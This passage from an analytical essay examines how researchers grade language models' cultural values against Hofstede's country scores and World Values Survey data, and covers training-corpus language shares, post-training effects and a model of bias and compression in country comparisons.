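Gerlach and Eriksson attribute the weak match with the official scores to the questionnaire rather than to the use of students. Students may be poorly placed to answer its many questions about bosses, but the same samples did reproduce national differences in another set of values, about autonomy, that the WVS had measured in representative samples (a correlation of 0.65 across 46 countries). Only one of the questionnaire's four power distance questions, the one about having two bosses, resembles a question in the original scale, and it had by far the highest correlation with the official scores, at 0.54.

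### Country scores as the correct answer

Despite this record, researchers often treat Hofstede's country scores as the correct answers for a language model. Luther and Brown do this, as do Masoud and colleagues. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had language models converse as people from different cultures, then used the resulting data to train versions of GPT-3.5 for eight cultures. They reported that these versions surpassed GPT-4 when judged against Hofstede's scores. They call this better "cultural alignment", which is justified only if a model that matches Hofstede's scores more closely also resembles the people of that culture more closely.

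Hofstede's individualism scores were 91 for the United States and 46 for Japan, but the scores that replaced them on The Culture Factor's website are 60 and 62. Suppose a model gives almost the same answers about individualism whether it answers as an American or as a Japanese person. By the old scores, it fails to reproduce one of the best-known contrasts in the field, and a researcher might conclude that it had imposed American values on Japan. By the new scores, it is almost exactly right. A second model that reproduced the 45-point gap would pass by the old scores and fail by the new. The free constant does not affect this example.

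The newer scores are also disputed. Komisarof and Akaliyski themselves disagree about Japan. Komisarof, an American who has lived there for 27 years, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States, and Akaliyski does not. Much depends on which groups count. Extended families matter less in Japan than they did, but many people are strongly loyal to their employers or university clubs, and Minkov's questions barely cover such loyalty. Still, several other international surveys put the two countries close together, so the contrast in Hofstede's scores is at least a doubtful standard for marking a model wrong.

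More generally, the mismatch between questionnaires can make an accurate model score badly. Suppose a model answered the 2013 questionnaire exactly as Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents did in all 57 countries. Its power distance scores would correlate with the official ones at 0.17. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, it would put about 45% of country pairs in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A study that graded it against Hofstede's scores would wrongly conclude that it had almost no ability to reproduce national differences.

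Researchers also have to state which scores they used, because several sets circulate under Hofstede's name. His website keeps the original individualism scores. The Culture Factor replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation on 16 October 2023, but kept Hofstede's for the other four dimensions, including the two that Minkov rejects. It renamed masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" without changing the numbers. A technical error brought back an older version of the scores for the first week of March 2025. Two studies could therefore grade the same model differently because they took scores from different websites, or from the same website in different months.

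*BOSS blog 1*, a post on Hofstede's website that defends the old scores, quotes Beugelsdijk and Welzel's view that such measures will remain usable "as long as the country scores are interpreted in a relative sense". Masoud and colleagues' check of the order of countries meets this condition, but Luther and Brown's distances from the scores do not. If younger people almost everywhere have become more individualist, a model that accurately described today's Chinese or French population could still give a result many points from a score that dates from around 1970.

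### Agreement through recall

Hofstede's scores are on his website and in textbooks, and thousands of papers use them, so the training corpora of large models almost certainly include them. When a model answers as a Japanese person would, it may be drawing on what it learned about Hofstede's work rather than on text by Japanese people. Its agreement with Hofstede's score would then not be independent evidence that either the model or the score is accurate. The managers at IMEDE had other limits as a comparison group, but they had not studied the country scores before they filled in Hofstede's questionnaire.

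A model answering from recall could more easily follow a country's reputation than reproduce its score. To arrive at a particular power distance score, it would have to know the formula and choose its answers to fit. The reputation may also differ from the score. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that the individualism chapter of Hofstede's 2001 book mentions Japan 40 times, almost always as an example of collectivism, although Japan's individualism score was slightly above average. A model trained on such passages could portray Japan as more collectivist than it is in Hofstede's data.

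GPT-5's answers look more like this than like exact recall. When it answered as a Japanese person and as an American, its power distance scores were 74 points apart, while Hofstede's scores for the two countries, 54 and 40, differ by 14. Stereotypes about Japanese hierarchy could have had the same effect even if the model had learned nothing from Hofstede's work, and one cannot tell from a gap like this which was responsible.

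Asking a model to state the published scores would show whether it has memorized them, but not whether they affect its answers when it responds as someone from a particular country. The errors in the scores offer a better test. If a model's answers made India more individualist than Greece and Argentina, as Hofstede's scores did and newer surveys did not, memorized scores would be a likely explanation. A researcher would need many such cases, because a model could make any one of these errors for other reasons.

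Strong agreement with Hofstede's scores under a country prompt would also be suspicious, and may be a worse sign than moderate agreement. If a model's answers to the 2013 questionnaire correlated with the official power distance scores at 0.6, they would match those scores far better than the answers of people in 57 countries did. Accurate imitation of those people could not produce that result. The correlation would suggest that the model had learned what each country is supposed to be like, from Hofstede or from others who describe countries in similar terms.

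### Surveys of whole populations as a yardstick

The WVS avoids several of these problems because it surveys general populations every few years and publishes the answers to each question. A researcher can put the same question to a model and compare its answers with the share of people who chose each option, without any formula or free constant.

Grading models against the World Values Survey (WVS) does not remove the risk of recall, since WVS results are also online, researchers discuss them widely, and developers may even train on them. Li and colleagues started their simulated conversations from questions in the WVS and Pew Research Center surveys, together with each culture's attitudes towards them. Grading the resulting models against the WVS would have been partly circular, so in that respect Hofstede's questionnaire was the better choice.

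Building a dimension from WVS answers also revives some of the old difficulties. Minkov's individualism scores cover 102 countries, but for 47 of them he and Kaasa used only three WVS questions, about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. Sweden ranks as the most individualist country on those questions, while the Netherlands ranks first on the seven questions in the 2015 survey. The choice of questions matters more for a language model than this small difference suggests, because developers probably pay special attention in post-training to how an assistant talks about homosexuality and abortion. Its answers to the three questions may therefore show little about how it treats loyalty to family or employer.

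Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject any use of survey statistics to grade models, whether from the WVS or Hofstede's framework. They argue that what a group regards as its culture often has little to do with differences in class or education, which some survey-based studies build into their comparisons. For example, people in Portugal enjoy fado whatever their schooling. They also object that matching a model to one set of survey results implies that it can handle only one culture at best.

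The second objection is sound when a study grades a model's default profile, because a single profile cannot be close to both Portugal and Japan if the two countries differ. Country prompts seem to answer it, since the model can then give a different profile for each country. But Branco and colleagues distrust those too because, they say, chatbot users do not begin their questions by saying where they live.

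A test of the effect used 327 factual questions that did not mention Portugal but that anyone who grew up there should be able to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when told to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The other six models improved by between 20 and 42 percentage points. The models evidently had much of the knowledge but did not apply it until the country was named. A default profile far from Portugal's scores is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about the Portuguese.

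Their first objection is less convincing as an argument against surveys. Portuguese people recognise fado as theirs, but the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire cover what people want and approve of, and rich and poor, or old and young, may well differ on those matters. A representative survey records that variation, which a quiz with one correct answer per question cannot do. A model could also know the year of Portugal's republican revolution and still advise a clerk in Lisbon to contradict her boss as freely as she might in Chicago.

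## What a training corpus samples

Hofstede knew the country and occupation of everyone whose answers he averaged. IBM's staff were an unusual group, but he could compare engineers in one country with engineers in another, and his critics could check how many Pakistanis had answered. No comparable record exists for the people who wrote a language model's training text. The closest substitute is a count of how much of the text is in each language, which omits most of what a survey researcher would want to know about the writers, including their countries and occupations.

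### How much of the text is in English

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists the shares of 24 languages in the October 2025 crawl, with rough numbers of speakers. For comparison, *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, a group that studies the languages used online, gives estimates for the whole web as of April 2026.

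| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Estimated share of all web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | 558 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% | 2.2% |

Neither set of shares is proportional to the number of speakers. Greek has about 13 million speakers and 0.5% of Common Crawl's pages, roughly 120 times as many pages per speaker as Hindi.

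The two sets also disagree with each other, and other counts do not resolve the disagreement. OBDILCI puts Chinese at only 2.8% of pages on the million most visited websites, partly because the popularity rankings favour European languages. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026. But in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, German falls from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and is back at 5.6% by 2025, which looks more like a change in measurement than in what Germans publish. English comes first in every count, but its share ranges from a fifth of the web to half of it, depending on the method.

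A language's measured share of a corpus also depends on the unit counted. Common Crawl counts pages by the main language that a program called CLD2 detects in each, so a one-line notice counts as much as a whole novel. CLD2 can mislabel pages, and in 2026 Common Crawl and its partners released a test covering 109 languages to help improve such labels. Models learn from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the software that splits it. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the same English text comes to 111.4 billion tokens with one splitter and 94.5 billion with another.

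A language's share of a corpus is hard to interpret unless the unit is given. Some researchers count bytes, the units of computer storage, but byte counts have their own distortions. In the training mixture of *TokEval* (2026), Russian makes up 18% of the bytes but only about 11% of the documents, because its documents are long and a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes where an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

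Developers can also change the proportions of the languages they collect. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full breakdown for one model. English accounts for 4.12 trillion of its 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%, and Spanish for 9%, about twice its share of Common Crawl's pages. Every language on the list is European, so there is no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. MrBERT is an encoder, a type of model that analyses text rather than holding conversations, so its mixture may differ a lot from a chatbot's.

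*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varies the English share of training tokens from 20% to 60%. In one series, English grows from 22 billion to 134 billion tokens while Arabic stays at about 3.3 billion, so Arabic's share halves from 3.0% to 1.5%. Only the amount of Arabic text, not its share, limits what a model can learn about Arabic speakers from their own writing.

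Outsiders know much less about the training text of the best-known chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which is whether the company discloses the languages in its training text. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. These totals cover much besides language, so a low score does not prove that a company keeps the share of each language in its training text secret. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but the downloads do not include the training text. Researchers who question such models usually have to use Common Crawl's language shares as a proxy, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did.

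### From writers to training text

Language shares result from a long process of selection, which starts with who writes online. Each IBM employee filled in one questionnaire per round, whereas on the web one company or keen blogger can produce thousands of pages and most people produce few or none. People who write in a second language add to that language's share, as when an engineer in Bangalore blogs in English. This may partly explain why Hindi has so few pages for its 609 million speakers.

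The next step is the crawl. Common Crawl has added web addresses for about 130 less-represented languages, but its crawler sends a header that requests English. This could matter a good deal, since OBDILCI estimates that 15% of all websites, and 34% of the most visited, are multilingual. If a Danish museum's website responds to the header, the corpus may include only its English version.

In December 2024, Common Crawl started a project to reduce the overrepresentation of English in its web archive. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, says the project aims for a dataset "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. That is a sensible aim for a web archive, but achieving it would still produce a sample of web pages, and a claim about a nation needs a sample of its people.

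Developers then filter the crawled pages, and they may filter different languages differently. Both TokEval and the study of translated summaries take their English from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages that a classifier rated as educational, and their other languages from FineWeb2, which has no such requirement. Comparing the two collections is like comparing one country's engineers with another's secretaries. If a model trained on such a mixture answered differently in English and in Russian, part of the difference might come from the contrast between educational pages and ordinary websites.

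Filtering also leaves very little text in most languages. According to *DCAD-2000* (2025), FineWeb2 covers 1,915 languages, with a large amount of data for ten and very little for 1,794.

Whether developers keep or remove duplicate texts, a training corpus doesn't count opinions as a survey does, once for each respondent who holds them. Common Crawl notes that its crawls contain duplicates. If developers keep every copy, a press release on fifty websites counts fifty times. If they remove the copies, a widely shared text counts as much as one that nobody read.

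Translation can add text in a language to a corpus without adding anyone who writes in that language. MrBERT's corpus includes 3.8 billion tokens of translations, though this is less than 0.1% of the total. In the study of translated summaries, a model condenses each English page to one sentence, and the researchers put a translation of that sentence into French, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili in front of the page. The equivalent at IBM would have been to translate American employees' answers into Urdu and count them as answers from Pakistan.

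Post-training comes last and involves a much smaller group of people. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, write that companies typically employ American crowd workers to rate models' answers. These workers are the closest equivalent in the process to IBM's respondents, because the companies hired them and presumably know where they live.

For the rest of the text, there is often no way to tell which country the writer is from. In Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl, 55% of addresses were under generic endings such as .com, and 42% were under national ones such as .fr. Common Crawl says pages under .com and .net cannot be mapped to a region. A polling company that reached too many graduates can give each graduate's answers less weight, but a model developer who suspected that the corpus held too much text by Americans and too little by Nigerians could not make the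 same correction, because text by both groups mostly appears as English.

### Why a language is not a country

Researchers often use language in place of the missing country, as Masoud and colleagues did when they counted default answers in English as American. This can hide large differences between countries that share a language. On Hofstede's individualism scale, Spanish-speaking countries range from 6 for Guatemala to 51 for Spain. A model that had perfectly absorbed the values in Spanish-language text would score somewhere in between, depending on how much people in each country write, and that score might not match any of the countries.

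Text about a country may also come from outside it. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared models' cultural sensitivity when questioned in English and in the local language. Models did slightly better in English for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan, and slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany. This may be because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and area studies, is in English. The evidence is thin, since it covers seven countries and the differences are only about one to six percentage points. But if this explanation is right, a model could learn about Korea largely from foreigners and still give answers that look well informed.

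Rystrøm and colleagues tested language as a stand-in for country more directly. They asked three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic such as work, family or religion. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and named no country. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers compared the share in favour with the share among real respondents to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

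Danish and Dutch were the most informative cases, because each is spoken mainly in one country. If a model takes its values from text in the language of the prompt, Danish prompts should produce answers like those of Danes. If English-language post-training matters more, the answers should be closer to those of Americans.

| Prompt language | Models closer to American than to local values |
|---|---|
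| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

"Local" here means the countries where people speak the language natively, so in English, the models were closer to Americans than to English speakers as a whole. The Portuguese result shows that the models did not simply express American values in every language.

The amount of text does not explain the pattern either. There is more Dutch than Danish text online (nearly four times as much in MrBERT's corpus), so if scarcity pushed models towards American values, Danish should have had the worse result. Skill in a language did not reliably predict how well a model matched local values. Gemma models that were better at a language did match them better, but among OpenAI's models this held only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative.

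The table makes the comparison look sharper than it is. In the human surveys, most pairs of countries the study considered correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, while the models' best correlation with any human population was about 0.4. So a model that was closer to the United States than to the Netherlands still matched both poorly. Its answers also varied more from one wording to another than the human samples did on resampling. The result is good evidence against equating a language with a country, but weaker evidence that the models' answers in Dutch reflect American values.

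### Which countries models choose

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, at the University of the Basque Country and Cardiff University, wrote 1,320 open questions on 66 cultural subjects, such as "What values shape family life?", and put each one to eight models in 24 languages. They told the models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. GPT-4o mini, one of the eight, also extracted the countries from all the models' answers, with 95–98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 items.

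The models mostly named countries where the prompt language is official. These countries received between 43% of mentions, for Cohere's Command R, and 78%, for GPT-4o mini. Within each language, mentions were spread across several countries. Mexico received 2,852 of the 6,935 mentions of Spanish-speaking countries in answers to Spanish prompts. Egypt received 1,645 of the 7,325 mentions of Arabic-speaking countries, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also came up often.

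Among the remaining mentions, Japan was surprisingly the most common foreign country in five of the eight models. The United States led in two, and the two countries tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash. This count excludes American examples in answers to English prompts, because English counts as the United States' own language. The exclusion does not explain Japan's lead, since Japan had 2,893 mentions and the United States 2,028 in answers to the English prompts alone.

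The amount of text in a country's language does not determine how often models choose that country. Chinese and Japanese have almost equal shares of Common Crawl, but in English the models named Japan about eight times as often as China. Russian has a larger share than either, and the models named Russia 57 times.

The models more likely learned which countries English-language writers treat as interesting examples of culture. Many Americans would also name Japan if asked for somewhere with distinctive manners or festivals. The preference for Japan would then be compatible with an American point of view, and it does not mean the models have Japanese values. The models were asked for examples, while Hofstede's respondents were asked what they wanted from a job. A model could choose Japan for every example and still have Luther and Brown's American-looking default profile.

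### What post-training changes

To find out when these preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight downloadable models before and after post-training, in English only. The average number of mentions per model changed as follows:

| Country | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
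| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 |

The post-trained models named more countries in total, but their mentions were more concentrated on a few. Normalised entropy, which is 1 when mentions are spread evenly and 0 when they all go to one country, fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on average, with declines in seven of the eight models.

The comparison between first-stage and post-trained models is imperfect. A first-stage model continues text and does not follow instructions, so it needed a prompt with worked examples. Even then, it failed to give a usable place for an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, against 13 after post-training. To test the effect of the prompt, the researchers gave the first-stage prompt to the post-trained versions of three OLMo models. The details changed, but the preference for the United States and Japan remained.

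Before post-training, the United States had twice as many mentions as Japan, but afterwards Japan caught up. If post-training had added nothing new and only made the models give the answer they already favoured more often, the United States should have pulled further ahead. That effect could still account for some of the concentration.

OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also releases intermediate versions of its models. These show that most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. In OLMo 2 7B, this stage raised mentions of the United States from 97 to 520 and of Japan from 64 to 130. In Olmo 3 7B, it raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and of the United States only from 186 to 212. After this stage, the two models favoured different countries despite sharing a developer, most likely because their example answers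 differed.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more alike wherever they come from. Their counts support this for Japan, since mentions of it rose in all eight models. The support is weaker for the United States, where mentions rose in four models and fell in four, three of which were versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Average mentions of China rose from 45 to 214 in the Qwen models but fell from 85 to 27 in the other five. The developer's choices evidently still matter, even when the questions are in English.

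The parallel with IBM weakens once a model is post-trained. Hofstede's later study of organisations suggested that companies change their employees' practices much more than their values, so a survey of employees could still reveal something about the countries they grew up in. But one study of language models found that a single stage of post-training can reorder the countries a model most often chooses as examples. Although that study did not measure values, its result is reason enough to doubt that a finished assistant's answers can be traced back to the mixture of languages in its corpus.

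### How much English explains

The dominance of English does explain some things about a model. Models named more different countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). The eight models named an average of 157 different places when prompted in English and 41 in Assamese. The training data probably contain too little Assamese for a model to learn much about the rest of the world from it. When at least half of a corpus is English, much of what a model learns about other countries also probably comes from outsiders.

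American norms absorbed from English text are a poor explanation for a model's default profile. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey respondents, mostly students, in 90 societies. When the models rated how appropriate people's behaviour was in 150 everyday situations, with no society named, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness to their answers, depending on the model. If the models had simply absorbed American norms, the United States should have come first at least once.

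Differences between developers are also hard to attribute to English. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models consistently prioritize values like autonomy and Chinese models values like harmony. But Luther and Brown found DeepSeek's default answers much closer to the United States than to China. The two results may not conflict, because a Chinese model can be closer to China than American models are and closer still to the United States. Chinese developers may use both more Chinese text and different example answers, so comparing finished models cannot separate the two influences.

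An experiment could test whether the mix of languages in the training data causes the American slant in models' answers. Researchers have already built training mixtures in which only the amount of English changes, and they could give models trained on them identical post-training and then the same values questionnaire. If the profile moved steadily towards the United States as English rose from 20% to 60%, that would be good evidence that it does. At present the claim rests mostly on the corpora being largely English and the profiles looking somewhat American. This is weak evidence, similar to inferring IBM's effect on its staff from the location of its headquarters in the United States.

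## Whether differences between countries survive in a model's answers

A model with an American slant could still show how countries differ. Hofstede's subtraction would remove the slant, but only if it moved every country's score by the same amount. His defence therefore applies to models only if their errors are mostly the same for every country.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose a country's true score on some dimension is *n*, and a model that answers for that country gets the score

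s = a + b·n + d

The term *a* is a bias that the model adds to every country's score. The compression factor *b* is the share of a real difference that comes through. If *b* is 1, gaps between countries keep their full size, and if it is 0, the model gives every country the same score. The last term, *d*, is a bias particular to one country, such as a stereotype about the French. Here are three invented countries:

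| True score | Model's score with a = 30, b = 0.4 and no d | The same with d = +15, 0 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 53 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 62 | 47 |

The countries are still in the right order in the middle column, but the range has shrunk from 60 points to 24. The right-hand column reverses the order.

The difference between two countries' scores is b·(n1 − n2) + (d1 − d2). Subtraction removes *a* but leaves the compression, *b*, and the country-specific biases, *d*. Compression also makes it easier for those biases to reverse the order of two countries. For two countries 30 points apart, the biases must differ by more than 30 points to do this when *b* is 1, but only by more than 12 points when *b* is 0.4.

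Researchers who say that a model "aligns" with a country could mean any of three claims:

- Levels: the model's scores equal the countries' scores. This requires *a* and *d* to be 0 and *b* to be 1.
- Distances: the gaps between countries have the right size. The shared bias can be anything, but *b* must be 1 and *d* the same for every country.
- Order: the countries come in the right sequence. Here *b* only has to be above 0, and differences in *d* have to be smaller than the compressed gaps.

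Hofstede claimed that his scores showed how far apart countries are, but a critic could accept the order of the countries without accepting the distances. Nobody can use his questionnaire to establish a country's absolute level, because each formula includes a constant that can be set freely, and that constant is part of *a*.

The data alone cannot fully separate *b* from *d*. The scores 53, 50 and 47 also fit a = 55, b = −0.1 and no country-specific bias. A common convention is to define *b* as the slope of the line that best predicts the model's scores from the survey's, and *d* as each country's distance from that line. The slope then equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the survey's.

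### Studies with Hofstede's questionnaire

In 2023, Masoud and colleagues tested whether language models' answers put countries in the same order as Hofstede's scores. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, in English, to answer as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, then compared the ranking on each dimension with Hofstede's using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for random guesses. Averaged over the dimensions, tau was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. GPT-4 did not get the full order right on any of the six dimensions, while random guessing would get about one right because three places have only six possible orders.

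Three places are too few to say much about a model, and these three models are now old. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) used twenty countries. They gave the questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models in each of twenty languages, telling each model that it was an average person from one of the countries. Averaged over the models, the country profiles were very similar, with scores near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension.

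Averaging across models could explain some of this bunching. If one model put Japan at 70 and another at 30, their average would be 50. But Sukiennik and colleagues say that all the models tend towards the middle, which suggests that *b* is low. Bunching alone does not show that the countries are in the wrong order.

They also calculated a "deviation ratio" for each country, its distance from the twenty-country average divided by the models' error for that country. A model that always gave the average would have a ratio of 1. A model that had the correct average and only compressed the differences between countries, with *b* at 0.4, would have a ratio of 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, for every country. The actual ratio was 1.99 for the United States and between 1.02 and 1.13 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain. For the other fifteen countries, the models did worse than if they had always given the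 average, with ratios below 1 and as low as 0.59 for Bangladesh.

Compression cannot push the ratio below 1, so the models must have made some other error as well. They could share a slant towards American scores, which would explain why the United States did so well and would disappear when one country's scores are subtracted from another's. They could also have a different bias for each country, which would remain after subtraction. Rankings of the twenty countries would help distinguish the two, but Sukiennik and colleagues report only distances.

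Luther and Brown studied eight models and six countries and found that some models spread the countries' scores far apart instead of bunching them. They measured the range of each model's scores across seven populations, one for each country prompt and one for the default. The range averaged 76 points per dimension for GPT-4.1 and 73 for GPT-5, but only 34 for Mistral Large. They think the two OpenAI models moved too far, which is consistent with GPT-5's exaggerated power distance gap between Japan and the United States.

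Rounding can both compress and exaggerate differences between countries. Suppose people's average answers to a question are 2.4 in one country and 2.6 in another, and a model always gives the nearest whole-number answer. It will answer 2 for the first country and 3 for the second. If the question has a weight of 35, a true difference of 7 points becomes 35. If the averages are instead 2.6 and 3.4, the model will answer 3 for both countries, and a true difference of 28 points disappears. Luther and Brown's results look somewhat like this, since most of the variation on each dimension came from one or two questions.

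Country prompts reduced the total distance from the six countries' published scores for seven of the eight models. The distance fell by 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but rose by 27% for Llama 3.1, the one exception. Summed over the models, it fell by 13% to 22% for the United States, China, Japan and India, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France.

### France and Japan

When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as a French person, all eight came out closer to Hofstede's American scores than to his French ones, by an average of 72 points summed over the six dimensions. This result depends on the levels of the scores, so a different choice of constants could change it.

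The power distance scores contain an error that adding a constant cannot correct. Hofstede scored France at 68 and the United States at 40. But DeepSeek-V3 must have scored lower when answering as a French person than as an American, because its French score was the lowest from any model and prompt.

A stereotype may be responsible. Luther and Brown observed that the models consistently gave democratic countries lower power distance than non-democratic ones. France is a democracy with a high score in Hofstede's data, so a model that relied on this stereotype would score it too low. In the formula, France would have a large negative *d*, which Hofstede's defence does not cover.

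Hofstede's masculinity score for Japan is very high, but the models gave low scores and did not raise them when told to answer as a Japanese person. This error matters less because the masculinity dimension did not appear in later surveys. The models also attributed the most national pride to people in India and China, which moved those countries' long-term orientation scores away from the published ones.

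### Asking in another language

Hofstede's subtraction works best if the questionnaire stays in one language. If a researcher asks a model about Americans in English and about Chinese people in Chinese, the shared bias *a* may differ between the two languages. It then does not cancel, and the difference between the profiles is partly due to language.

Luther and Brown separated language from country in their companion study of six models. The table gives the total distance from each country's published scores, summed over models and dimensions:

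| Language | Country in the prompt | Distance from American scores | Distance from Chinese scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 655 | 1,350 |
| English | The same country | 682 | 948 |
| Chinese | None | 868 | 1,145 |
| Chinese | The same country | 855 | 1,059 |

Asking in English and naming China produced a closer match to Chinese respondents than asking in Chinese and naming China, the opposite of what we would expect if language and nationality both helped a model imitate them. Telling the model to answer as an American had almost no effect in Chinese, reducing the distance only from 868 to 855.

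The models behind these totals differed widely. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when asked in Chinese with no country named (a distance of 89), and GPT-4o when asked in English with China named (115). Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when answering in Chinese as a Chinese person. These are distances from published scores, so they are weak evidence of whether each model got the difference between the two countries right.

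Tests of personality and thinking style also give mixed results. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested GPT and Ernie, a Chinese model. The study found that both models gave more relationship-focused and context-aware answers in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute how robust those tendencies are.

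Other researchers in China gave five models a 60-question personality test in English and Chinese, repeating each test thirty times. Their study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*, and PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026) lists the models as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. Switching from English to Chinese moved two of the models' openness scores in opposite directions. If the switch revealed a difference between English-speaking and Chinese culture, both scores should have moved in the same direction. At least one of the shifts must come from something else, such as how that model's developer trained it in Chinese.

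*Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers to another personality questionnaire varied weakly but significantly between languages. When the researchers kept the language the same and named five English-speaking countries, the model also produced a distinct, stereotyped personality for each one. Country prompts in a single language are therefore the fairer test of Hofstede's defence, because they hold language constant.

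### The best results for country prompts

Some studies have found that country prompts work well. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) reports an experiment with a sample of 8,000 in which GPT-4 answered a ten-question personality test as an American or a South Korean. Its answers reproduced the differences between the two countries on all five personality factors. Random guessing would get the direction of all five differences right one time in 32. GPT-4's average ratings were too high, but this bias doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for both countries. The researchers chose the two countries because earlier work suggested large differences between them, so this was a fairly easy case.

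*Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) covered many more countries. It compared three GPT models' answers to English-language survey questions with survey data from 107 countries. According to Sukiennik and colleagues' summary, the models' default answers were close to those of Western European countries, and a simple country prompt reduced the bias.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, report the strongest results, from newer models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5). They asked the models what share of the population in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to ten WVS questions, rather than asking them to play a person. They then placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression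 values.

The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Naming the country reduced this error to between 0.15 units (Gemini) and 0.24 units (Qwen). The map has no free constant, so these results are good evidence about levels as well as distances.

Daryani and colleagues also measured the separate parts of the error. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries an average of 0.04 to 0.12 units too far towards self-expression, and Gemini had no such bias. Compression was much weaker than in Sukiennik and colleagues' study. In five of the eight comparisons (four models on two axes), the spread of the countries did not differ significantly from that in the survey. Compression was strongest for Claude on the traditional–secular axis, where the spread was 65% of that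 in the survey.

Gemini's small errors suggest that most of the countries are in the right places, which a normal spread alone does not show. If Gemini's errors and the countries' true positions have similarly shaped distributions, an average error of 0.15 against an average distance of 0.40 implies a correlation of roughly 0.93. Gemini would then put about 12% of country pairs in the wrong order on a given axis.

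Country-specific bias remained, mainly in Asia. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries with the largest errors. Thailand's error was 0.40 units, as large as the average country's distance from the centre, while Iran's was only 0.09. If the models misplaced the Asian countries in the same direction, their answers would still give a roughly correct comparison of Japan with Taiwan, but not of Japan with Germany.

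The choice of countries and questions probably helped the models. Daryani and colleagues included only countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times since about 1999. The map is also widely reproduced, so the models could be recalling it, as they could with Hofstede's scores. The models' accuracy on these 40 countries is therefore weak evidence that they would be accurate on countries that nobody has surveyed.

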